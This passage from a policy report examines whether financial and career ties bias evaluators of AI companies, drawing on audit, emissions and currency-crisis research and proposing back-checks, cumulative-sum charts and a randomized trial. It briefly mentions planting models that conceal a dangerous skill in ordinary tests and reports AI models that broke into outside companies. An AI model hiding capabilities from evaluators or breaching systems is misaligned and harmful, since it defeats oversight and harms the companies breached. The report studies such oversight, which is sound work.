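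| Bennett and colleagues | Customers who can go elsewhere | 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations | Higher pass rates at stations with more competitors |
| Lundh and colleagues | Sponsorship by the manufacturer | Review of 75 papers | Favourable results 27% more likely, favourable conclusions 34% more likely |
| deHaan and colleagues | Later job at a private law firm | 336 lawyers, 284 civil cases | Tougher enforcement on average |
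| DeFond and colleagues | Fees for other services | Companies in financial distress | No link with auditors' warnings that a client might fail |
| Frankel and colleagues | Fees for other services | Listed companies with different fee mixes | Higher fees went with more signs of manipulated profits |
| Myers and colleagues | Long service by the audit firm | Listed companies over many years | Fewer extreme accounting adjustments |
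| Carey and Simnett | Long service by the partner | Australian listed companies | Fewer warnings that a client might fail |

Only the Gujarat study used random assignment, so most of these results have other possible explanations. A manufacturer may mainly sponsor trials of drugs it already expects to work, which would make sponsored research look more biased than it is. An audit firm may drop difficult clients and keep those with simple, honest accounts, which would make long service look harmless.

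The studies also differ in how well they can check an evaluator's findings. The Gujarat researchers retested the same chimney with the same equipment. Researchers who study auditors often have to rely on accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that does not come from cash received or paid. Large accruals can indicate manipulation, but a fast-growing honest company may have them too. Such a noisy measure can hide a real effect, so when some audit studies find no link, that is fairly weak evidence that ties are harmless.

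### Whether leniency or skill pays

The two studies of job moves reach opposite results, probably because the new employers wanted different things. A company gains when an analyst overrates it, and it may be grateful later. A law firm that defends companies against the securities regulator wants a lawyer who knows how to build a strong case, and it can check the lawyer's public record of winning such cases in court. It has little use for someone who went easy on another firm's client. The regulator's lawyers may behave differently where contacts matter more than skill, and deHaan and colleagues found some signs of softer enforcement among those based in Washington.

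*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) supports this explanation with evidence from the rating industry. It found that investment banks tended to hire the analysts who had rated complex securities more accurately. A rating agency that treated every departure to a bank as a sign of capture would therefore often have suspected its more accurate analysts.

AI companies may hire evaluators because they are good at finding dangerous flaws or because they write favorable reports. Counting the staff who leave an evaluator for Anthropic cannot show which of these got them hired. It would help to compare each person's findings about their future employer with their findings about other companies, much as Cornaggia and colleagues did with ratings.

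Another drawback of job moves as an early signal is that outsiders usually learn of them only after the findings are out. When an analyst joins a company whose rating he or she worked on in the previous year, American law requires the rating agency to review that work. An AI evaluator could adopt the same rule and have someone else recheck the past year's findings.

Competition for customers can distort findings even without any personal tie. A driver who fails an exhaust test can go to a different station next year, and Bennett and colleagues found that stations facing more competition were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each driver provides a tiny share of a station's revenue, so measuring that share would not have revealed the problem, but measuring how easily clients can leave might have.

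An auditor's knowledge of a company can also offset the bias that comes from familiarity with its managers. A long-serving audit firm knows where errors are likely, while a long-serving partner may have become friendly with the managers. This could explain why long service looks harmless in the study of firms and harmful in the study of partners, though the two studies also covered different countries and used different measures. If this explanation is right, an AI evaluator could keep its experience of a company while rotating the people who sign the reports.

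### A tie can predict distortion and still flag mostly sound findings

The medical figures show how both views of ties can be partly right. If half of the independent studies of a treatment have favourable results, an increase of 27% means that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies do. Sponsorship is then a real warning sign, but 50 of those 64 studies would have been favourable without it, so throwing out all 64 would lose far more good evidence than bad.

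Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). A reader who checked only the methods would therefore have missed much of the difference, which might come from choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. An AI company could similarly influence an evaluation by deciding which tests to allow, even if the evaluator ran every test properly.

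The effect was much larger in Gujarat, but even there about 71% of readings under the old arrangement were not false passes. A regulator can use the difference in error rates between tied and untied evaluators to decide how many back-checks to move from one group to the other. Each industry would have to measure that difference separately.

### No equivalent test for AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of whether an AI evaluator's ties predict errors in its findings. Policy documents mostly argue by analogy with other industries. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the US agency's report on AI accountability, calls independence "crucial to sustain public trust" and notes that it is basic to auditing elsewhere. That is reasonable, but the studies above disagree about which ties do harm, and the harm seems to depend on what the evaluator stands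 to gain.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, a California law passed in September 2026 lets the state designate organisations as AI verifiers if they can show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Officials will have to decide what counts as independence without knowing which ties have distorted AI evaluators' findings.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from evaluators' own accounts. For its risk assessment of four AI companies in early 2026, METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced this choice and its high bar for disputing redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between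 companies.

This shows a tie affecting how an evaluator works, but not how much, or whether it changed any conclusion. If a company facing a bad report used the option to withdraw silently, the missing report would also bias later statistics, making evaluators look more lenient and companies look safer than they were.

### METR's November report

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering interviews and other data, METR judged that the true speed-up could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

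Some of METR's findings were unwelcome to Anthropic. ETV Bharat reports that METR compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's estimate was also higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure included newer models Anthropic had not released.

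METR also discounted alarming numbers from Anthropic's staff, who estimated in informal polls that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because staff had given them little thought and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a whole company.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in the report of about 100 pages, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

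The report disproves the strongest claim against ties, that an evaluator that depends on a company for access will never publish anything awkward about it. It can't show how often such evaluators hold back, and it provides no evidence about the effect of payment, since METR took no fee.

It is also unclear how awkward the main finding was for Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and the company's chief executive was already arguing that AI was speeding up its own development. The criticism of the August risk report is better evidence of independence, because it was aimed at something Anthropic had told the public.

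Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so something it saw or heard at Anthropic changed its mind. The data may have persuaded the team, or it may have picked up the company's outlook through about 15 interviews and close work with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. Outsiders would need the redacted evidence to judge which explanation is right.

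In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

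A captured evaluator might criticise a company's reasoning and still endorse its conclusion, but a sound evaluator would do the same if better evidence supported that conclusion. Telling them apart requires an independent measurement of the risk, which neither case has. Both cases also involve the same evaluator and the same company, so they provide little evidence about evaluators with other ties.

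### A comparison that would settle it

A trial for AI evaluators could follow the Gujarat design but vary payment and checking separately. It would also need to know the truth. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. An independent body could do this with AI models by training some of them to have a hidden flaw, such as a dangerous skill that they conceal in ordinary tests, and mixing them with unaltered ones. The trial would then run as follows:

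1. The body assigns evaluators to models by lot, with the same access, time and right to publish.
2. A second draw decides who pays. In half of the assignments, the model's developer pays the fee and can hire the evaluator again. In the other half, a common fund pays the same fee and chooses the next evaluator by lot.
3. A third draw decides whether the evaluator expects a back-check.
4. Reviewers who do not know the result of any draw count the flaws that each report missed or played down, and the false alarms on unaltered models.

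If evaluators paid by developers missed more flaws only when they expected no back-check, frequent back-checks would be enough to prevent this, and ties would matter mainly where checks were rare. If they missed more whether or not they expected a back-check, ties would be a useful signal by themselves. If payment made no difference, a regulator could choose whom to check based on other ties, such as access, instead.

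The less harm the tie does, the larger the trial needs to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as Gujarat's, 29% against 5%, researchers would need about 40 independent judgements in each of two groups. For a gap of 10% against 5%, they would need more than 400 in each. Several judgements by the same evaluator provide less information than the same number by different evaluators, and the field has few evaluators, so a small effect could take years to detect.

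Evaluators might also behave unusually well in a trial, and a single fee is a weaker incentive than years of access to a leading AI company. Researchers should therefore make the same comparison in real audits. Anthropic's three tiers of access don't allow this comparison, because the company decides who goes in which tier and evaluators in different tiers examine different risks. Illinois will offer a better opportunity. Kalkar and colleagues report that large AI developers there must have an independent audit every year from 2028. The state could assign randomly chosen auditors to some developers, let the others choose their own, and have a separate team recheck a random sample of the findings in both groups.

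## How monitoring would run and how early it would warn

Regulators can start monitoring AI evaluators without waiting for such a trial, but monitoring is useful only if it warns them in time. How early an alarm comes depends on how frequent and how noisy the measurements are. Its usefulness also depends on what people are required to do when it goes off.

### Laws that could support monitoring

Three state laws enacted in 2026 and a bill in Congress each supply part of what a monitoring programme needs.

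California enacted two of the laws in September. Under the first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence. It may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

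The other Californian law creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must be on the register to sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The law may therefore not cover voluntary work, such as METR's at Anthropic. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

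Illinois went further in July by making audits compulsory. A company that develops the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, which gives developers time to prepare, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

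The proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the US Department of Commerce. The table draws partly on Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of all four measures.

| Measure | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Criteria for designating verification organisations, and yearly reports from them | Any duty on developers to hire one |
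| California AB 1405 | Registration of auditors from 2029 | Auditors' revenue, clients and shareholdings |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit from 2028 | A public body to approve or assign auditors |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | An assessment every six months by a licensed organisation | Any force until Congress passes it |

### A baseline, a register and a log

A monitor first needs to know how an evaluator behaves when little depends on its findings. For American AI audits, the best time to find out is 2027, before the Illinois duty begins. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, could give several evaluators the same models that year and record how far their scores differed from each other and from the Center's own. This baseline would be imperfect, because evaluators are already competing for the work these laws will create. Comparing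 evaluators with each other is also essential because one that was lenient from the start would look normal against its own past scores.

The next task is to keep a register of ties, covering fees, other business, staff moves and terms of access. California's agency is the obvious choice to keep it, since it has to run a register of auditors anyway. But to join that register, an auditor only has to give its name and contact details, the laws it audits under, its certifications, a short description of its services and its standard procedures. The law lets the agency adopt further standards of independence, so it could perhaps require auditors to disclose financial ties without new legislation.

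The same register could hold a log of changes to methods, because auditors must update their entries within 90 days of any important change. A developer can release a new model in less time than that, and reports under SB 813 are due only once a year. Neither law requires an evaluator to state whether it had seen the results before it changed the method. To address this, Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator record a plan before testing begins, with the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. The evaluator would then have to justify every later change and report the planned tests separately from those it added along the way.

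Good records also let people search later for signals that nobody knew about at the time. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and discovered that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, and the article argues for the federal bill, but its account of the delay comes from Anthropic's own disclosure. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so an investigator could search old audits in the same way.

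### Random back-checks

Neither Californian law provides for back-checks, and LegiScan's summary of the Illinois law, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists rules on access, record-keeping and publication but none on repeat measurements. This is the most serious gap, because back-checks are the hardest signal to fake.

The body that designates evaluators could run the repeat tests if it chooses which findings to retest and the evaluator has no say in who repeats the work. Kalkar and colleagues want such a body to review a mix of randomly selected evaluations, evaluations with serious consequences and evaluations that drew credible complaints. A reserve fund would pay for repeat tests, and neither the companies that financed it nor the original evaluator could veto them. The monitor should use only the random selections to estimate how often an evaluator is wrong, because the other two groups are likely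 to contain more errors than usual.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a current practice in which outside assessors repeat some of a developer's own tests, mostly those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a reasonable way to use scarce experts, but the assessors would not recheck a falsified result that passed by a comfortable margin.

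The number of checks needed depends on how common false findings are. If a share p of findings is false, the chance that n random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5% false and 45 checks, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%.

| Share of findings that are false | Random checks for a 90% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 230 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 29%, as in Gujarat's old audits | 7 |

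These figures assume that a back-check always detects a false finding. If it detects only 80% of them, the number of checks needed rises from 45 to 57.

An evaluator that issues few findings needs fewer checks, but the monitor has to check a larger share of its findings. If an evaluator issues 40 findings a year and two are false, the monitor would have to check 27 for the same 90% chance of catching at least one. The monitor could get more data by treating each task in an evaluation as a separate finding, but one mistake in the setup can spoil hundreds of tasks, and checking them all would then reveal little more than checking one.

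Kalkar and colleagues also suggest collecting data the way forensic laboratories do, by secretly adding cases with known answers to an evaluator's routine work. This would be harder with AI models than with blood samples, because an evaluator working inside a company usually knows which model it has been given and why.

Repeating an AI test is also difficult in practice. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and that a model's results vary from run to run. A developer should therefore keep a frozen copy of each evaluated model until the deadline for back-checks. The back-checker should run the test several times to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for a false finding.

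### Thresholds and responses

A regulator should publish its alarm thresholds in advance, along with the consequences of crossing each one. If it decides what an alarm means only after seeing which evaluator triggered it, it can excuse an evaluator it likes or needs.

Suppose the regulator makes 45 random checks of an evaluator's work. It opens an inquiry if the checks reveal one false finding, and stops giving the evaluator new work if they reveal three.

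| True share of false findings | Chance of an inquiry | Chance of a pause in new work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 1% |
| 5% | 90% | 39% |
| 15% | Over 99% | 97% |

A careful evaluator that makes an honest mistake in 1% of its findings would have to answer questions fairly often but would rarely lose work. The rule is much less reliable for the evaluator in the middle row. If the regulator checks 45 findings and three are false, the true share of false findings could plausibly be between about 1% and 18%, so the regulator should order more checks before doing anything drastic.

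The responses could run in four steps:

1. In an inquiry, the evaluator gets a fixed time to explain the discrepancy and may dispute the back-check.
2. If the explanation fails, the evaluator repeats the faulty analysis at its own expense.
3. After serious or repeated failures, it gets no new assignments while the regulator checks more of its work.
4. If those checks also go badly, the regulator reassigns its current work to another evaluator.

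The first three steps broadly follow Kalkar and colleagues, who would also let the designating body revoke an evaluator's status. California's agency will be able to suspend a verification organisation under SB 813, but it still has to write the procedures. Under AB 1405, the agency can investigate only after it receives a report of a violation, so an alarm on a chart might not be enough without a complaint. According to CalMatters, the law leaves complaints about licensed accountants to the state's accountancy board. A monitor would therefore have to deal with two authorities if an accounting firm and a specialist laboratory shared an audit.

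Reassignment is the hardest step, because the state laws let the developer choose its evaluator. If a regulator suspended a lenient auditor in Illinois, the developer could hire another lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund whose administrator, independent of the companies, would choose and pay the replacement.

Some checks should follow events instead of a fixed schedule. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Either office could then order a back-check of the developer's latest audit. Brundage and colleagues also want reviews after serious incidents and new releases, and they want an audit's conclusions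 to lapse automatically once their assumptions stop being true.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Back-checks can catch a false finding, but an evaluator may also become slightly more lenient each year without any single finding looking wrong. Factories have the same problem when a machine slowly drifts out of adjustment, and since the 1950s many have used the cumulative-sum chart to detect it. The chart adds up small deviations according to the formula

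S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) measures, in standard deviations, how lenient evaluation t was relative to the baseline. It could be the gap between the evaluator's score and the back-checker's. The monitor subtracts an allowance, k, at each evaluation so that ordinary noise does not build up. The total, S, never goes below zero, so years of strictness cannot offset later leniency. An alarm goes off when S rises above a limit, h.

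In this invented example, k is 0.5, h is 4, and the evaluator becomes more lenient from the third evaluation.

| Evaluation | Leniency, x | Total, S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 4.2 (alarm) |

All eight results are within two standard deviations of the baseline, so anyone looking at them one at a time would have seen little to worry about. The chart detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about eight evaluations on average, while a rule that flags only single results more than three standard deviations from the baseline would take about 44.

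This chart would give a false alarm for a sound evaluator about once in 336 evaluations. Many monitors would also run a chart for unusual harshness, and the two together would give a false alarm about once in 168. These averages assume that results are independent and normally distributed.

The main problem is delay. Eight evaluations would take four years at the FRONTIER AI Act's rate of two a year. Under the yearly audits in Illinois, a shift in 2028 might not set off the alarm until about 2036. Even at the pace of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, detection would take about two years.

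| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Evaluations to detect it | At two a year | At one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | 13 years | 27 months |
| 1 | 8 | 4 years | 8 months |
| 2 | 3 | 20 months | 3 months |

A monitor could lower the limit to get an earlier alarm. With h at 2, the chart detects a shift of one standard deviation after four or five evaluations, but a sound evaluator sets it off about once in 39 evaluations. If ten evaluators each produced two evaluations a year, the monitor would get a false alarm roughly every two years. That rate would be acceptable if the alarm only led to an inquiry, but much too high if it led straight to suspension.

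More measurement speeds up detection without adding false alarms. If the monitor repeats four times as many tasks in each evaluation, and their errors are independent, the noise halves. A shift of one standard deviation then becomes two, and detection at two evaluations a year takes 20 months instead of four years. The monitor could also chart quantities that change more often than published findings, such as the time a company takes to answer requests for access. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous automated monitoring of an AI system's behaviour and settings, which would give evaluators, and so their monitors, new data every day.

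A short baseline, however, can cause many false alarms. The average of four evaluations has a standard error of half a standard deviation. If those four were stricter than the evaluator's normal work by that amount, a sound evaluator would set off the alarm about once every 27 evaluations instead of once every 336. With only 2027 available for the baseline, a monitor would need many repeated tasks and several evaluators to make it reliable.

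### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

The Volkswagen diesel scandal is a rare case where we can compare the dates of several warnings with the date of exposure. Before a new model could go on sale in the European Union, one country's authority had to approve it based on laboratory tests. Manufacturers could choose the country and paid the laboratory, so the authority and the laboratory both had a reason to please them.

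The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared cars' official fuel and carbon dioxide figures with the fuel that drivers used. The comparison covers both figures because a car's carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns. Real emissions were about 8% above the official figures for new cars in 2001, about 21% in 2010 and about 38% in 2013. The laboratory test left out air conditioning and much fast driving, which could explain a steady gap but not one that grew so much. The gap widened fastest after 2007, as European governments were tying taxes and then fines to the official figures. The ICCT thought that manufacturers were increasingly exploiting loose test rules, often legally.

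The ICCT published the series only in 2012, retrospectively, so the lead time before Volkswagen's exposure was about three and a half years. An alarm set at ten points above the 2001 level would have gone off by 2010, five years before the exposure, if someone had been calculating the series at the time.

The signal also concerned carbon dioxide, while Volkswagen's cheating concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, software that recognised a laboratory test and made the car's pollution controls work properly only then, so the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. Running the controls less can save a little fuel, so the device would not have widened the gap in carbon dioxide and may have narrowed it slightly. The gap was good evidence that the laboratory test had stopped representing the road, and therefore a good reason to measure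 other pollutants there, but it was not evidence of a defeat device.

Direct measurements of nitrogen oxides came from road tests, in which researchers attached portable equipment to the exhaust.

| Date | Event | Time before public exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The European Commission's own research centre reports diesel cars emitting two to four times the legal limit on the road | About 4 years |
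| May 2014 | West Virginia University publishes road tests of three diesel cars in the United States | 16 months |
| December 2014 | Volkswagen begins a recall that it says will fix the problem | 9 months |
| September 2015 | Volkswagen admits to the device, and US regulators announce it | None |

The ICCT had commissioned the 2014 tests because it expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to show Europe that diesels could be. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit on most routes, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally met it. Two affected cars were enough to expose the problem because every car with the software had the same fault. The 45 checks calculated earlier are needed when false findings are scattered at random, but a monitor can find a systematic distortion with far fewer.

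The European Commission did the least, although it had the most warning. It treated the 2011 results mainly as evidence of a defect in the laboratory test and began designing a road test for future cars, which did not apply to new models until September 2017. It left national authorities to police cars already on sale, and they relied on the same laboratory test that the software was designed to pass. A strict authority also risked losing work to another country and hurting its own country's car industry. The European Parliament's inquiry concluded in 2017 that no authority in the EU had looked for defeat devices before September 2015, although EU law had banned them for years. The inquiry also criticised the Commission for lacking the political will to act.

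The authorities' inaction is consistent with capture, but also with metric fixation, since officials could point to a valid certificate for every car. We can't tell from the record which was at work. The Commission could also honestly argue that the gap between laboratory and road results looked like the product of a bad test rather than fraud by one company, because it affected nearly every manufacturer.

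American regulators acted on the 2014 results, but took 16 months to get a confession from Volkswagen. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and the regulators let it try a recall. California's air regulator then ran its own road tests on repaired cars and found that they still exceeded the limit. Volkswagen confessed when the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

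All of these warnings came after the harm had begun, because cars with the software had been on sale since about 2008. An investigation in 2011 could still have kept several years' worth of those cars off the road. Most of the delay in Europe came after someone had measured the problem, when no authority had a duty to investigate, and charting the data faster would not have changed that.

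## What evidence would validate a signal

A duty to investigate requires a rule about how strong a warning has to be to trigger an inquiry. People who worry about ruining honest evaluators will want something close to proof of capture, while those who worry about another diesel scandal will want an inquiry after the first odd result.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think that observers allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in several industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, took a senior job at a company the agency regulated. They accept that capture is plausible in such a case, but object that critics often treat plausibility as proof and then demand that the government abolish the agency.

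### The standard of proof for capture

Under their standard, anyone who alleges capture has to define the public interest, show a shift away from it, and show that the industry intended the shift and helped to cause it.

Carpenter and Moss don't say whether the public interest is what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or what a calculation of costs and benefits favours. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld as the standard. An AI evaluator's published criteria could serve the same purpose. If an evaluator promised to fail any model that deceived its testers and then passed one that did, observers could tell that it had broken its promise without needing a theory of the public good.

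Knowing who gained is not enough to show a shift. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. They also criticise the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who noted in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a workplace standard on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed that the cost of complying kept newcomers out. The standard might also have survived through inertia, because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public supported it.

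A correlation between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes is not enough to show that the industry has captured the agency. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, call the evidentiary standards of research on capture "rather low", because few studies rule out other reasons for the correlation, such as a real overlap between the industry's interest and the public's. Similarly, an evaluator that sided with Anthropic in nine out of ten disputes might be captured, but it might also have sided with Anthropic because Anthropic was right in those nine.

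Intent is the hardest part to prove. The published method for the World Bank's Doing Business ranking defines a sound result, and the later correction of China's rank shows a shift away from it. But the investigators mainly described pressure from the Bank's own leadership, so a strict reader could still call capture by China unproven.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, The New Rambler's review of the book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that its authors admit probably no case meets it without controversy. That may be tolerable for historians, but it is a serious problem for anyone testing a warning signal. Researchers need confirmed cases of capture to measure a signal's sensitivity, and this standard would give them almost none.

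Researchers can test signals against something easier to establish than capture itself. For example, they could count an evaluator as a confirmed case if random back-checks showed that its errors favoured the company much more often than they went against it. The back-checks wouldn't show why the errors occurred, but a signal that predicted them would still be useful, and investigators could look into the motive afterwards.

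Someone also has to make these judgements, and Carpenter doubts that courts are suited to the task. He thinks inspectors general have the right investigative tools but are already too busy, and he warns that universities depend on corporate and government money. He would like agencies to face regular scrutiny against an agreed capture "index", but nobody could trust it until it had passed the kind of test this section describes.

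### What an alarm is worth

When capture is rare, most of a signal's alarms can be false even if the signal is fairly accurate. Suppose researchers have records of 200 evaluator-years (each is one evaluator's work over one year), and the evaluator was captured in 10 of them. A signal with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 8 of those 10 and 19 of the other 190, so only 8 of its 27 alarms, about 30%, would be correct.

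A flagged evaluator here has a 70% chance of being sound, but it is easy to misread the 10% false-alarm rate as that chance. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) illustrates this error with a California criminal trial. An expert witness calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. A lower court convicted a man who matched it, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1968. Among millions of people, several might fit the description, and the calculation didn't show which of them was guilty.

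A regulator could wait until two signals go off. If the signals are equally accurate and independent, both will flag 64% of the captured evaluator-years, or 6.4 on average, and 1% of the sound ones, or 1.9. The share of alarms that are correct rises to 77%, but the regulator misses 3.6 of the 10 captured evaluator-years instead of 2.

A second signal adds much less evidence when it shares a cause with the first. Suppose an evaluator wins a large contract from a developer. Its share of revenue from that developer rises, and it hires some of the developer's former staff to do the work, so the contract sets off two signals even though it may be innocent. In the last row of the table, half of the sound evaluators that set off one signal also set off the other, instead of a tenth. Among captured evaluators that set off one signal, nine-tenths also set off the other.

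| Rule for raising an alarm | Captured, flagged (of 10) | Sound, flagged (of 190) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| Either of two independent signals | 9.6 | 36.1 | 21% |
| Both of two independent signals | 6.4 | 1.9 | 77% |
| Both of two signals with a common cause | 7.2 | 9.5 | 43% |

A regulator can look for a common cause by counting how often two signals coincide among evaluators that have passed their back-checks. Independent signals should coincide in about 1% of evaluator-years, but in the last row they coincide in 5%. The most promising pairs are signals from different sources. For example, an auditor's fees and the results of a surprise re-measurement share fewer innocent causes than its fees and its hiring.

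The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the response to an alarm. Investigating all 27 evaluators is worthwhile if catching one captured evaluator saves more than about 3.4 times the cost of an investigation. This condition is easy to meet when an investigation consists of a few back-checks. Suspending all 27 would take work away from 19 sound evaluators and might leave some AI companies with nobody to assess them.

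Economists who forecast currency crises have had the same argument. Central Banking's *Bar should be lowered for early warnings on currency crises* reports on a working paper by Fabio Comelli of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who thinks warning systems should flag more crises, even if false alarms increase. This view is compatible with Carpenter's caution if an alarm only starts an inquiry. Carpenter's standard suits a public accusation or the abolition of an agency, where a mistake does much more harm.

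### What happened when economists tested their warnings

Research on currency crises has already gone through most of the stages that research on evaluators has yet to begin. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed monitoring monthly economic indicators. An indicator gives a signal when it crosses a threshold, and the signal counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months.

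Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, explain how the method chooses each threshold. It sorts the months into four groups:

- A: a signal, and a crisis within 24 months
- B: a signal, but no crisis
- C: no signal, but a crisis
- D: no signal and no crisis

The noise-to-signal ratio is then

[B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the sensitivity, and the method picks the threshold that minimizes it. A useless indicator has a ratio of 1, and the invented signal for captured evaluators has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 0.125. In Berg and Pattillo's estimates, the best currency indicator, the inflation-adjusted exchange rate's deviation from its trend, scored 0.25. At a base rate of 5%, only 17% of the alarms from an indicator with that ratio would be correct. The share was higher for currencies because much more than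 5% of months fell within two years of a crisis.

In this method, each country's threshold is a percentile of its own history, such as the cutoff for its highest 10% of readings. Setting thresholds this way for evaluators would be a mistake, because an evaluator that had always been lenient would set off the alarm no more often than a strict one.

Berg and Pattillo then tested how well the method would have predicted the 1997 Asian crisis using only information available beforehand. They set the thresholds using data up to April 1995, combined the indicators into one estimated probability of a crisis, and applied it to later months. The last column shows ratios calculated from their counts.

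| Alarm when the estimated probability exceeds | Alarms | Correct alarms | Pre-crisis months missed | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 117 of 122 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 83 | 31 | 91 of 122 | 0.61 |

The 50% cut-off has by far the better ratio but would have been almost useless, because it missed 96% of the months that preceded a crisis. A low ratio can mean only that an indicator rarely gives a signal. Anyone who proposes a signal for captured evaluators should therefore report its sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately.

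At the 25% cut-off, a crisis followed 37% of the months with an alarm and 24% of the months without one. Berg and Pattillo found that this was statistically significantly better than guessing, but their 460 monthly observations apparently came from only 23 countries. Successive months in one country are not independent tests, and successive years of one evaluator's work would not be either.

Even the record on past crises changed when another researcher recalculated it. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, tried to reproduce the original results with data from the same source. Kaminsky and colleagues had reported that 13 of 14 indicators gave at least one signal before half or more of the crises, but Edison could confirm this for only seven. She attributed the differences partly to revised data and partly to uncertainty about how the original study had treated missing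 months. The ranking of indicators also depended on the measure used. In her larger sample, the real exchange rate ranked first on the noise-to-signal ratio but 15th on the share of crises it signalled at least once.

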